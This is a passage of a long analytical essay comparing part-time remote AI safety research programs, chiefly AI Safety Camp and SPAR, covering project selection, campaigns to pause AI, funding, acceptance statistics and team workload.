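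This evidence suggests only that a few hours of a busy expert's time did not matter much to capable participants. Steiner thought that more supervision might well improve the research. Interviews with participants are also a poor way to find out whether a mentor would have caught their mistakes, because people can't report errors that nobody pointed out to them. Linsefors later commented that Steiner's description fitted her own view of the camp very well, though she had helped to organise only the first of the editions that the interviews covered.

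The coordinator said that in the camp's early days the organisers also considered evaluating participants, so that they could recommend the best ones to senior researchers. They decided against it because they thought people would feel watched and start competing with each other. They also thought they couldn't properly judge work on such varied problems, a difficulty that applies equally to judging finished projects.

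### What leads say

Tristan Williams, a former AISC research lead, probably wasn't experienced enough to lead a project in SPAR, by Williams's own account. AISC's organisers judged the application largely on the idea, and Williams was able to carry it out. Williams thinks AISC fills a gap by letting people who have read a lot but done little complete a concrete project, which other programs can then use to assess them. This is a good argument for admitting leads like Williams, although it is mostly about what the lead gains. Williams adds that two members of the team went on to focus on AI safety, but doesn't claim to know what they would have done otherwise.

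Chris Leong, who gives a more detailed account, took part in the 2020 camp and returned to lead a project on "wise AI advisors", meaning AI systems that would help people make wiser decisions. His initial idea was to build them by imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples of good behaviour. During the project he concluded that this was too narrow and that he should study wise advisors in general. He also decided that, given his background in building communities, he would do more good by establishing the topic as a subfield than by only pursuing his own research. Team members found readings he would have missed and had ideas he would never have considered, and the weekly meetings made him finish work he would otherwise have put off. According to ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, he continued the research in a fellowship that summer.

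Leong was clearly learning on the job, partly from the people he was leading. This arguably supports Linsefors's view that a lead doesn't need to be the team's teacher, but it also means that his team members had applied to a plan he later came to think was too narrow. They may not have minded, and he was proud of what they produced, but only his account is available. He and Williams were both writing in support of a fundraiser, and a lead whose team had fallen apart would be unlikely to comment there.

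Leong's one criticism was that AISC should filter its projects more. He thought the organisers were too reluctant to judge which directions were worth pursuing because they saw participants as adults who could decide for themselves. That expects a lot of people who are new to the field. He argued that if every project needed a strong account of how it would help, participants would develop their own sense of what makes work useful and become much more valuable researchers. Linsefors answered that the organisers already require a theory of impact that makes sense, and that it is one of their main criteria.

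They were describing different standards, since an account can make sense without being strong. A program that takes every proposal above a minimum will accept some that are merely coherent. Leong's point also counts against the claim that a weak project is better than none. Volunteers on such a project get research practice, but they may also pick up its lead's poor judgment about what is worth researching.

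The organisers have since moved some way towards Leong's position. Ellen promised a closer look at research assumptions for AISC12, which is meant to give participants stronger research intuitions, much as Leong wanted. This would add to the organisers' work in October, when they are already short of time, and they planned to look for a third organiser only if they raised more than the basic cost of the edition.

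## Which projects are accepted, including campaigns to stop or pause AI

AI Safety Camp's organisers accept any proposal that meets a minimum standard, so projects have not had to compete for places, as Linsefors told donors on the funding page for the eleventh edition (AISC11). But if 40 good proposals had arrived for AISC11, its two organisers would have had to choose among them.

### The minimum standard

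The assumptions behind a project's theory of change have to be plausible, but the organisers don't have to share them. AI Safety Camp can accept projects based on a wide range of views, which it describes on its page for the eleventh edition. Some people think aligning an AI with any one person is not too hard, and that the remaining work is to align it with everyone or to prevent misuse. Others think nobody can make fully autonomous AI safe, so nobody should build it.

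AI Safety Camp (AISC)'s organisers ask whether a project's assumptions are reasonable, so they can accept projects that contradict each other. A funder would usually ask how likely the assumptions are to be true. Someone who sees a 2 percent chance that alignment is impossible will put a low value on a project that helps only in that case. The AISC11 list includes Jobst Heitzig's team, which is working on a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Heitzig's agents would try to increase humans' long-term power instead of maximising some measure of what humans want. Another team on the list recruited for Stop AI, which demands a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence that would rule out very capable versions of Heitzig's agents.

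Linsefors explained her reasons in early 2024. She had tried many approaches to AI safety, had changed her mind often and was still unsure which perspective was correct. She saw a significant chance that the solution to alignment was something nobody had thought of yet, and believed that people would find it only by following their own ideas. Each organiser can also accept a proposal without the others' agreement, so an unusual proposal needs only one organiser's support.

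The low bar also fits the program's emphasis on learning by doing. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors insists that every project aim at real impact, but says this is as much for learning as for the output. Working out why a project would help is part of the training. On this view, the camp loses little by accepting a project that is unlikely to succeed if the lead has thought seriously about why it might work.

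### Where the organisers are strictest

Linsefors told donors that the organisers are strictest about possible harm. Their rule against advancing AI capabilities is hard to apply, as several projects in *AI Safety Camp 10* show.

Johannes Mayer proposed to write the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of training a neural network to find them, so that people could reason about the resulting system. Success would be an enormous advance in capabilities. Anton Zheltoukhov suspected that existing models could do much more with better prompts and supporting software, in which case safety tests underestimate them. But measuring this hidden ability probably requires building some of that software. Lovkush Agarwal wanted to take a tool that automates machine learning research, from the first idea to the finished paper, and adapt it for safety research.

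All three have a sensible safety argument, and the organisers must have judged that it outweighed the risk. Their decision was probably easier because a few volunteers were unlikely to work out the algorithms of intelligence by April.

Other proposals carry a risk of misuse. For AISC11, Yuqi Sun planned an algorithm to bring out rare and possibly catastrophic behaviour in AI agents. Sun acknowledges in a section on downsides that the work could point attackers to weaknesses to exploit. But a company can't fix a failure that nobody has found, so if the organisers refused every project of this kind, they would exclude a lot of useful testing.

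### Three editions by kind

Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023) summarised all 29 projects offered in AISC9, including one that Pochinkov led. The table below combines that list with the camp's own lists for the next two editions. It uses the organisers' headings, with similar ones merged. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. Agent foundations is the more mathematical study of what goals, plans and agents are.

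| Kind of project | AISC9 | AISC10 | AISC11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop/Pause AI | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Governance and public decisions | no heading | no heading | 5 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent foundations and other conceptual work | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluating models and risks | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Methods for making AI safer | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 6 | no heading |
| Total | 29 | 32 | 27 |

Projects don't always match the headings they are listed under. AISC9's evaluation group also included work on steering models, and one AISC11 project that searched for recurring patterns in a model's computations belongs with interpretability by subject. The camp also accepted governance projects before it had a heading for them. AISC10 listed a course on gaps in AI law under Stop/Pause AI. Its leader, Marcel Mir, had been a team member the year before.

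Interpretability has shrunk even after these corrections. The organisers set no quotas, so the mix depends mostly on who applies, although they can encourage some kinds of proposal. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, Ellen (2024) invited proposals that had a clear scope, would robustly help to stop or pause AI, and respected other communities' concerns about it. Linsefors suggested putting the Stop/Pause projects first on the website to give them extra attention.

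Projects to stop or pause AI have remained a minority, at between a seventh and a fifth of each edition. Two of the five in AISC10 still had no lead when the project list came out. The program counted 31 teams for that edition, so at least one of the 32 listed projects probably never ran.

In another appeal, apparently for AISC11, AI Safety Camp told donors that the number of Stop/Pause projects was doubling to 10. The published list reaches 10 only if the governance projects are counted, unless the camp left some projects unpublished. Joel Christoph's simulation of a market in computing permits could reasonably count as Stop/Pause, because it would help governments limit training. Jonathan Kallay's project fits less well, because Kallay doubted that protesting for bans was the only way to change AI companies and wanted to give consumers more leverage over them. Kallay also closed the project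 to "rationalists, transhumanists, etc.", which excluded much of the readership of LessWrong, where the camp advertised it.

### A growth plan, a legal campaign, a proof and a forecast

PauseAI is a grassroots organisation that wants a worldwide moratorium on developing dangerous AI. Chris Gerrby's AISC10 team set out to write a strategy for PauseAI to gain more volunteers, donors and protesters within 6 to 12 months. The team would study movements that had grown quickly, examine PauseAI's current tactics and recommend changes. The project suits part-time volunteers because the work ends in a document and PauseAI could see within a year whether its membership had risen. One weakness of the method is that movements that stayed small may have used the same tactics as those that grew. The plan also treats size as critical to success, but a large movement can still provoke opposition or ask for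 the wrong thing.

Critics had warned that a mass movement for AI safety could look manufactured or fall under the control of its funders. Ananthi Al Ramiah's AISC11 project started from this worry. Al Ramiah planned survey experiments to find messages that increase public demand for responsible use of AI without damaging the credibility of the people who spread them.

Remmelt Ellen's AISC9 project dealt with companies' use of copyrighted work to train AI models, which Ellen called "data laundering". He hoped court injunctions would force companies to pause the training and release of large models. He was looking for lawyers to file takedown requests under American copyright law and do the groundwork for a lawsuit in the EU. Programmers would build a tool to show artists whether their work was in a training dataset. The plan depends on courts ordering companies to stop. If a court awarded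 damages instead, or the two sides agreed on a licence fee, training would become more expensive but would continue.

This was the only copyright project on AISC9's list, so it is almost certainly the one that Mir joined. Mir describes a technical method for meeting the EU's disclosure rules. The team submitted the method to a consultation by the EU's AI Office in the summer of 2024. This is milder than a lawsuit, because a company that discloses its data can go on training. Disclosure would still help artists, who can hardly sue over their work without knowing who used it.

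In AISC10, Ellen's team worked on a proof that people could not control AGI well enough to stay safe. Forrest Landry had devised the argument, called the hashiness model, and Anders Sandberg was putting it into mathematical notation. Volunteers could help construct or check the proof. Ellen also planned a day at a whiteboard with Sandberg in Oxford or Stockholm.

Ellen outlines the argument as follows. A more intelligent machine needs more components, and the number of ways those components can affect each other and their surroundings grows faster than the number of components. Any control system can detect, model and correct only some of these effects. Evolution can act on all of them, because whatever helps the machinery persist or spread will tend to remain. The gap between the effects a control system can handle and those evolution can act on widens as the machine grows.

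A simplified case shows why the gap would widen. Suppose that only interactions between pairs of components matter, and that the capacity for control grows in proportion to the number of components. A machine with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. This tenfold increase in components raises capacity tenfold but the number of interactions about a hundredfold.

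The counting is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that the uncorrected effects are dangerous. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules, because their motions average out. The proof would have to show that AGI's side effects do not average out, and that evolution would favour deadly ones strongly enough to defeat a system built to prevent them. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in AISC6 and continued his project from it at Apollo Research, discussed the argument at length with Ellen and remained unconvinced. Ellen says Bushnaq thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to correct for such effects, a view Ellen says he has examined and found unsound. A formal version of the argument would at least let them identify the premise they disagree on.

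The camp told donors that the effort to formalise uncontrollability had received $305,000 in grants. Its list of grants shows $170,000 and $135,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both under an AISC7 project called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety". Together they are more than a fifth of the $1.4 million the camp says its projects have raised. The grants show that a funder thought the idea worth pursuing, but they don't show that the argument is correct.

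Three AISC11 projects came from a single group, Groundless Alignment, which advertised them as separate tracks (Groundless, 2025). One, AI 2037, explored the claim that AI will keep struggling to have "integrity", much as language models have kept making things up. The group said this could continue for a while even as AI becomes more intelligent and efficient. The claim is so broad that it is nearly impossible to refute, since it is compatible with almost any improvement in AI. The group partly addressed this by asking participants for specific bets and forecasts, along with evidence for and against. Sahil, the lead, warned that the proposal had an unusual style and told people who found it engaging to consider applying, which probably turned away some of those most likely to object.

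The MoSSAIC track addressed Matt Farr's worry that capable AIs might propose new kinds of AI that existing interpretability methods can't make sense of. Farr had already written a position paper and wanted teammates with strong coding skills to help design experiments. The third track, Autostructures, was about designing new interfaces for a period when AI is cheap and fast but only moderately intelligent.

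### Whether the projects have become worse

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund before what he believed was the 2023 edition. He reviewed the leads and teams directly and later wrote that he "felt unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads". He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, and he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the leads seemed much weaker to him than in past years, so he didn't want to judge the new camp by the record of earlier ones.

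His reasoning fits the change in format. When participants chose their topics after admission, a funder could judge only the participants. Once leads had to write plans in advance, a funder could read them and count weak ones against the camp.

In her reply to donors, Linsefors pointed out that this was one person's opinion and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of the field's work. The camp had always supported a broad range of directions. She guessed that the new structure had led Habryka to pay more attention to individual projects, or that this batch was less to his taste, but she acknowledged that the format might produce less exciting projects. She argued that the camp's openness had let in the few projects he liked as well as the ones he disliked.

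An AISC6 participant who looked briefly at AISC9's list thought its projects were no worse on average than those of 2022, and was surprised because established researchers had proposed the earlier ones. Habryka had reviewed a different edition. Having several independent readers rate proposals from different years, without knowing the year, could show whether quality had fallen or reviewers simply disagree, but neither side did this.

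Habryka's objections had widened by January 2025. He said people close to the camp had told him it had become worse, and that he would advise people against taking part because of Ellen, whose arguments he found incomprehensible. A commenter on *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)* also blamed the leaders, including Linsefors, rather than their political views. Ellen complained that Habryka was judging his arguments without saying what was wrong with them. Habryka replied that people had already spent many hours explaining this to Ellen.

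Linsefors didn't see how Ellen's views could have affected quality, because Ellen had accepted no project that Linsefors would have rejected, and the leads ran their projects with little involvement from the organisers. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts Linsefors's standard, but Habryka's complaint about the 2023 projects covered nearly the whole list, including those Linsefors had accepted.

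Chris Leong worried that the camp expects newcomers to judge projects for themselves. Linsefors had addressed this concern a year earlier, writing that participants are adults and that leads must give them enough information to decide whether a project is worth their time. She said she took seriously the case of one person from the previous edition who regretted joining and could have learned more elsewhere, but that she regularly met alumni who had found the camp useful.

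Newcomers can judge the hours, skills and planned output from a project description, but they will have more trouble judging whether its central assumption is controversial. They can make a sensible choice about a disputed idea only if they know it is disputed. The published summary of the hashiness project named its funder and presented Landry as a polymath, but did not mention that at least two researchers had argued with Ellen about the project's reasoning and rejected that reasoning.

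### Stopping AI and working with AI companies

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, made a small donation to the eleventh edition but hesitated to give more, partly because of the projects to stop or pause AI. He disliked the polarisation he thought they introduced. He wrote that if he had to choose a side, he might even favour getting AGI sooner. He described his views as shallow and not strongly held.

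Ellen answered that the camp had hosted about five such projects in each of its two most recent editions, and roughly five times as many other projects. He asked whether the polarisation came from the idea of a pause or from the way people campaigned for it. He argued that slowing down would give alignment researchers more time, so they had no need to see it as a threat. He also asked why it would be better to have AGI sooner. In his view, self-modifying machines that no longer needed human workers would lead to mass destruction, however many competing designs there were.

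The figures would reassure donors who worry about the camp's overall direction, but not those who think the campaigns do harm, because part of every unrestricted donation pays for the organisers' time, and Ellen spends much of his on these projects.

Stop AI's proposal is the most confrontational of them. It sought organisers to mobilise their communities for nonviolent resistance. It argued that nobody can have experimental evidence, before building a superintelligence, that it will stay safe forever, and that nobody could shut it down afterwards, so people must assume that controlling it is impossible. This conclusion is too strong, since a lack of evidence that something can be made safe does not show that it can't. The argument is better as a case for caution, but it relies heavily on the claim that nobody could shut the system down, because people use many technologies without proof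 of permanent safety and can withdraw most of them when something goes wrong.

Linsefors supported all the Stop/Pause projects too. She thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed in time and that too few people were speaking up, though she wanted campaigners to polarise as little as possible. By her account, Ellen believes that nobody can make AGI safe. Linsefors thinks it is probably possible but needs more time, so she wants some people to work on technical alignment while others try to slow AI down. Because of this disagreement, they split an earlier edition into two streams, each with its own organiser.

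The organisers agree more about the companies. They told donors that they consider jobs at OpenAI net negative and are seriously concerned about jobs at other companies building AGI. Linsefors thinks much of the AI safety community is far too friendly with these companies. Ellen worries about "safety-washing", in which a company uses safety research to make a dangerous system look safe instead of limiting itself to systems it can make safe. He told donors that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this was a reason not to donate.

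Despite these views, AISC has accepted projects that companies could use. In AISC11, Adrians Skapars's team studied simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for worrying behaviour, and hoped to influence how AI companies deploy safety measures. Martin Leitgab wanted to rank the preferences of leading models so that their developers could improve training and testing. Ellen himself was keen on technical projects that would expose safety problems so thoroughly that companies would have to deal with them.

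### A closer look at assumptions

AI Safety Camp promised to check research assumptions more strictly for its twelfth edition, and it could do so without rejecting more proposals. The organisers could ask each lead to name the assumption that other researchers are most likely to dispute, publish the answer and let applicants decide. That would keep the minimum standard and give newcomers information they now often lack. Leong's proposal goes further, since the camp would accept only projects with a strong case.

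If AISC12 followed the usual calendar, the organisers judged its proposals in October 2026. They do not appear to have said publicly whether they applied the stricter check or whether any proposal failed it.

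## SPAR and other remote programs with mentors

AI Safety Camp's organisers work through each proposal with its author, who may have little research experience. SPAR relies more on the author's record. AISC accepts a year of a PhD as sufficient experience, whereas SPAR typically looks for mentors with at least the experience of a late PhD student or a graduate of the full-time MATS fellowship. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at AI labs may propose any project within SPAR's subjects. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to propose projects close to research they are already doing, and undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional cases.

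The rule for junior mentors deals with a weakness of AISC, where nobody on a team may know the subject well enough to catch a mistake. A second-year PhD student supervising an extension of their own thesis has a fair chance of noticing a wrong result.

### From three campuses to Kairos

SPAR began as a program that matched students around the world with advisors. Groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organised it. According to an early SPAR page, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, the organisers took applications in two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford in quarters. The first wave had 18 projects, mostly in alignment. When recruiting for the second, SPAR hoped for more work on governance and engineering.

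Kairos split off from the Centre for Effective Altruism in mid-2024, its chief executive writes in *What I'm currently up to* (2026). Its first SPAR round, in Spring 2025, ended with an online "Demo Day" that SPAR (2025) said would feature more than 40 projects. SPAR expected to accept over 200 mentees for Fall 2025, and by Kairos's count that round had 309 mentees and 80 projects. Spring 2026 had 136 projects, more than 120 mentors and more than 400 mentees, according to the chief executive, who calls it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

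The number of projects therefore grew by 70 percent from Fall 2025 to Spring 2026, while the number of mentees probably grew by much less. Fall 2025 had 3.9 mentees per project. Spring 2026 would have needed about 525 mentees to match that ratio, but "more than 400" suggests it had far fewer. With 400, projects would have averaged about three mentees each, compared with five members besides the lead on an average AISC10 team.

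Some mentors supervised several projects at once. SPAR's Spring 2026 project list includes three from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all about how countries could enforce an agreement to limit AI. One is about how to monitor AI chip production during a halt in AI development. Another is about whether existing chips are secure enough for inspectors to rely on, perhaps with simple additions such as video cameras. The third is about a proposal to restrict the bandwidth between a group of chips and the outside world.

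SPAR's organisers could add projects this quickly partly because they do less work on each one. Mentors had until December 5, 2025 to apply for the spring round and heard back on December 15. Kairos, which had about four staff before its recent hiring, can hardly have discussed more than 130 plans with mentors in those ten days, even if many arrived early. Published researchers need less help with a plan than most AISC applicants do, but SPAR's growth depends on finding more of them with time to spare.

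The Fall 2026 round is running on a similar schedule. Mentees had until August 18 to apply, according to Effective Altruism's Opportunities Board. Kairos does not seem to have published the number of projects or mentees, so the spring figures are the latest available. If the dates match last year's, the round will end around December 20.

### What mentees work on, and with whom

SPAR projects usually start from data, a question or a plan that the mentor already has. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI experts four times about the future of their field, offered mentees the survey data and asked them to look for patterns and publish their findings. Gabriel Kulp, who works at the think tank RAND but mentors in a personal capacity, wanted to know whether an eavesdropper could learn what a model is writing from its chips' radio signals or power use. Rohan Gupta, an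 independent researcher, planned to test how well language models can hide their thoughts from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Adrians Skapars's AISC11 team studied similar classifiers, so SPAR and AI Safety Camp can differ more in supervision than in subject.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg compares the public project lists of SPAR, AISC, MATS and another fellowship, Pivotal, and treats the projects as bets that reveal what senior researchers think is worth doing. That describes SPAR well, but many AISC projects come from people who are still working out what they think.

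SPAR also tells mentors they will get help with their own research. A mentee is therefore something like an unpaid junior research assistant whom the mentor also teaches, while an AISC team member tries out a plan with a near-equal. The mentee is less likely to spend three months on a hopeless idea, but may get the part of the project the mentor least wants to do.

The range of subjects has widened as the program has grown. When SPAR announced the spring round, it said it would take any project related to making sure that "transformative AI goes well". Its list of subjects includes legal personhood and economic rights for AI systems. Biosecurity projects don't have to be about AI, but their results must have some potential to prevent or limit AI-assisted attacks, and SPAR generally won't accept laboratory work because participants are remote. Scher's projects would be useful to a government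 that wanted to halt AI development, but they are still research. AISC accepted a project to recruit members for a protest group, which would fit poorly with SPAR's description of what it supports.

Mentors supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week. With four mentees, that is between half an hour and two and a half hours each, including time spent reading their work. Charlie Steiner's interviews with early AISC participants suggested that mentors who put in little time added little. SPAR could easily have the same problem at the low end of its range, and someone who mentors three projects must either work long hours or give each project little time. Applicants would benefit from knowing how many hours a mentor has promised, because the hours affect whether they can expect brief advice or joint work.

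SPAR checks on projects during the round by requiring regular written reports. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for prospective mentors, specified a midterm report and a final one. The midterm report should reveal a stalled project while there is still time to rescue it. AISC's calendar has weekly team meetings but no comparable report to the organisers. Neither SPAR report shows that the research is correct. The mentor is mainly responsible for judging that, and has an interest in the project's success.

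SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses, thirty times the $1,000 per project that AISC requested for its twelfth edition. A budget that size makes experiments on large models much easier to plan. Mentees don't get a salary or stipend, and an earlier version of the website, from SPAR's first year under Kairos, described it as a volunteer program. MATS pays $1,250 a week, according to cleverhack.

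On that earlier website, SPAR also invited more junior mentors to test whether leading research suited them, which is close to what AISC offers its leads. SPAR's current criteria for mentors don't include this invitation, so the two programs are now less similar in this respect.

### How mentors and mentees find each other

SPAR lets each mentor select their own mentees. Applicants answer some general questions and a separate set for each project they choose. The mentor writes the project questions, draws up the shortlist and decides how many people to take, which may be none. Most mentors read applications as they arrive, so applying early helps. SPAR doesn't require research experience and says that many mentees have had none, but mentors often want a particular skill, such as economics or fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data).

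Demand varies widely between projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in Fall 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. If each had taken four people, about the average for that round, the first would have accepted 1.6 percent of its applicants and the second 80 percent. The actual rates are unknown, since mentors set their own numbers, but the choice of project matters a great deal. SPAR puts a "Fewer applications" badge on projects with little competition, but warns that the badge attracts people, so these places can fill up quickly.

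Its other advice is to apply to many projects. In Fall 2025, 13 percent of people who sent one or two applications got into a project, compared with 20 percent of those who sent three to five and 33 percent of those who sent six to ten. An applicant could easily conclude that sending eight applications instead of one would raise their chance from 13 to 33 percent.

To see what the figures can support, suppose that every application had the same chance p of success, whoever sent it, and that the results were independent. The chance of at least one acceptance from n applications would then be

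1 − (1 − p)^n.

If people in the lowest group sent 1.5 applications on average, their 13 percent success rate implies that p was about 9 percent. People who sent four applications should then have succeeded 31 percent of the time, and people who sent eight, 52 percent. The reported rates for the groups around those numbers were 20 and 33 percent, so additional applications seem to have helped much less than the first. One would expect this if mentors look for similar qualities, because a person rejected by one mentor is then more likely to be rejected by the next. People also presumably apply first to the projects that suit them best.

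Even the smaller increase may not come from the extra applications. Answering eight sets of questions takes many evenings, and people who do it may be more committed, better prepared, or have skills that more mentors want. In an extreme case, 33 percent of those who sent six to ten applications and 13 percent of those who sent one or two would have got a place with their first application alone. SPAR's figures would then be the same, even though the extra applications gained nobody a place.

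Another application gives an applicant another chance of being accepted, unless writing it takes time away from a better one, so SPAR's advice is probably reasonable for anyone with a free weekend. Kairos could measure the benefit by encouraging a random half of its applicants to apply to two more projects and comparing the two groups' results.

People have also applied these figures too broadly. The acceptance rate of about 20 percent commonly given for part-time remote programs comes from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a May 2026 LessWrong guide that took it from SPAR's middle group of applicants. The guide calls SPAR the default place to start and describes AISC as more selective. But according to AISC's own statistics, 41 percent of applicants got onto a team in its tenth edition and 65 percent in its ninth.

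SPAR's overall acceptance rate is harder to establish because SPAR gave a total of 1,500 applications in a forum comment without making clear which round it meant. If each application came from a different person, SPAR accepted 21 percent of applicants if the round was Fall 2025, or at least 27 percent if it was Spring 2026. Both rates are well below AISC's, but SPAR's applicants may differ from AISC's, so a lower rate doesn't prove that its mentees are stronger.

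### What SPAR reports about its results

SPAR says on its page for prospective mentees that most of its projects result in papers, and further down that they lead to published papers or preprints with mentees among the authors. The second claim is much weaker, because a preprint is a paper that researchers post online themselves without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. SPAR does not say how many projects it counted or over which rounds. For Fall 2025 alone, "most" would mean more than 40 papers, and a list would let anyone check.

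SPAR also says that ICML and NeurIPS, two of the leading machine learning conferences, have accepted its research. It doesn't say whether the research was accepted to the main programs or to the smaller workshops. The *Roadmap*, which ranks such papers by how much they help a career, explains that workshops are easier to get into. A few acceptances in the main program would be a respectable result for a part-time course, but SPAR has run well over a hundred projects, so they would be little evidence about the typical one.

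According to the page for the May 2025 Demo Day, projects from that spring's round had been accepted at both conferences. But NeurIPS makes its decisions in September, so it could not yet have accepted a project that started about three months before the event. The accepted projects probably came from an earlier round.

Demo Day is a small online conference where teams show posters and give short talks to researchers from organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and MATS. SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes there over one year. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) announced more than 90 projects for the December 2025 event, although Kairos counted only 80 in the round. Some projects may have continued from earlier or started outside the normal calendar. The organisers published the higher figure before the event, so it can't show what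 share of projects reached the end.

The evidence on jobs consists of statements that give no totals and a few testimonials. A former mentee named Greta received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the program and started just as it ended. She thought the experience had helped her get the job. It may well have, but Google made the offer in the middle of the three-month project, so it cannot have been judging the finished research. SPAR chose which mentees to quote, and Kairos doesn't seem to have published a review that tracks who in a round finished, who published and who found work in the field.

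There is better evidence that some collaborations last. One Spring 2026 project, on how well AI agents understand the situation they are in, continues work that the same mentors, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, began with other mentees. The first project was useful enough for them to want another. SPAR says that many mentors invite mentees back or hire them, which would be one of the easier claims to quantify.

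### Other remote programs in 2026

Apart Research selects people by watching them work, starting with its weekend hackathons. According to the *Roadmap*, 5 to 20 percent of submissions lead to a place in a four-to-six-week "Studio", and about 40 percent of Studio participants go on to a fellowship of four to six months. The overall success rate from hackathon to fellowship is therefore roughly 2 to 8 percent. This makes the Apart Fellowship much harder to reach than SPAR, although many people probably enter a hackathon without wanting a fellowship.

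A weekend's work is probably better evidence of ability than written answers, and applicants find out whether they like the work before committing months to it. However, they have no assurance that the weekend will lead to anything further. In a description from the first half of 2026, Apart Research advertised the fellowship as fully remote, at 10 to 30 hours a week, with projects defined by experts and support for computing and travel. It now presents its hackathons and fellowships as ways to develop promising ideas, which suggests that fellows can also bring their own projects. Apart Research counts more than 100 fellows and 60 publications so far, but its research staff also publish, so some of those publications may not be by fellows.

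MARS, based in Cambridge, England, puts two to four people on a team with an experienced mentor. Applications for its fifth round closed on April 15, 2026. Teams first work together full-time for a week in Cambridge, with travel funding, then continue remotely and part-time. AISC originally put the remote work first. MARS's order fits the Prague participant's view that teams mainly need to meet in person to agree on a plan.

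The Project Incubator at Sentient Futures is for people interested in AI's effects on animals, whether AI systems might be sentient, and related questions. Its latest round ran for ten weeks, from August 31 to November 9, 2026, with 5 to 10 hours of independent work a week. Mentors hold a weekly call of 30 to 60 minutes and give some written help between calls. Like AISC, the incubator accepts practical and field-building projects as well as research.

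BlueDot, which runs short introductory courses on AI safety, offers an even smaller program, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. It takes 30 hours online, about a fifth of the time expected of an AISC11 participant. That is too short to expect a substantial finding, but a beginner can learn whether they enjoy running experiments. The *Roadmap* groups the sprint with hackathons and training courses, as preparation for programs like SPAR. It warns that even after this preparation, people will probably need several part-time programs before they have a strong result.

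Algoverse runs two programs. Its AI Safety Fellowship, which started in the winter of 2025–26, is free to participants because philanthropic money funds it. Its older research program charges tuition, about $3,000 according to a commenter on the *Roadmap*, who saw the program as an extension of the college admissions industry. Algoverse's founder replied that the fees pay for mentoring and computing, that students who need financial aid get it, and that Algoverse's papers are a "rounding error" among the field's submissions. A reader then counted 10 papers co-authored by the founder among the 223 at one 2025 NeurIPS workshop, or 4.5 percent.

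Both numbers could be right, since the founder was talking about the whole field and the reader about one workshop. But if a single company can account for that much of a workshop, a workshop paper is weak evidence of unusual talent, including one from a free program.

The table leaves out Algoverse and BlueDot's sprint, which is too short to compare with the others. The selectivity figures for AISC and SPAR count people, while Apart's rate starts from hackathon submissions.

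| Program | Who proposes projects | Who supervises | Hours | Pay | Selectivity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC | Project leads | The lead, who also works on the project | At least 10 a week for about 14 weeks | Mostly none | 41% of applicants joined a team in AISC10 | AI safety research, governance, campaigns to stop or pause AI |
| SPAR | Mentors | The mentor, for 2–10 hours a week | 5–20 a week for 3 months | None; projects can apply for up to $30,000 in expenses | 13–33% in Fall 2025, depending on the number of applications | AI safety, policy, security and welfare; biosecurity |
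| Apart Fellowship | Experts, and probably some fellows | Expert mentors | 10–30 a week for 4–6 months | None; computing and travel support | Roughly 2–8% of hackathon submissions | AI safety research |
| MARS | Unknown | Experienced mentors | One full-time week, then part-time | None; travel funding | Stricter than SPAR, according to the *Roadmap* | Technical AI safety and governance |
| Sentient Futures Project Incubator | Unknown | A mentor, in a weekly call of 30–60 minutes | 5–10 a week for 10 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Animals and AI, artificial sentience, related practical work |

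## Hours, coordination and dropout in part-time remote teams

A team of five volunteers who each work ten hours a week for 13 weeks, roughly the length of a SPAR round, puts in 650 hours. That equals about 16 weeks of full-time work by one researcher, but no team spends all of its hours on the project.

A team of five people who each work ten hours a week for 13 weeks has 650 hours, and a one-hour weekly meeting takes 65 of them. If two people leave after week 4, the team loses 180 hours, or 28 percent of its total. After meetings, that leaves 423 hours for the project over the full 13 weeks. The three who stay must also find out what the other two had done. If one of the two wrote the code and left no notes, somebody may spend a week's ten hours getting it to run.

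When people give fewer hours, meetings and messages tend to take up a larger share of their time. AI Safety Camp asked AISC9 team members for at least five hours a week, including meetings and the messages between them, so an hour's call could take a fifth of a member's time. By AISC11 the minimum was ten hours. According to its earlier website, SPAR expected mentors to hold a weekly team meeting and to meet each mentee individually every week or two. A mentee who works five hours a week and has both calls in the same week, at an hour each, has three hours left for research. A mentor who spends an hour with the team and half an hour with each of four mentees has used three hours, one more than SPAR's minimum for mentors, before doing any reading. Still, half an hour with an experienced researcher may be the most useful part of a newcomer's week.

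Waiting for help does more damage than a count of hours suggests. A member who gets stuck the evening after the weekly call loses little if the lead answers messages within a day, but loses one of the project's 13 weeks if the lead answers questions only in meetings. While waiting, an employee would work on something else for the same employer, but a volunteer has plenty to do outside the project.

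### Where the time goes

Most participants have a job or a degree to finish, and they put less time into the project when those get busy. AISC editions end in April and SPAR's spring rounds in May, so many students have to write up their results when they also need to revise for exams.

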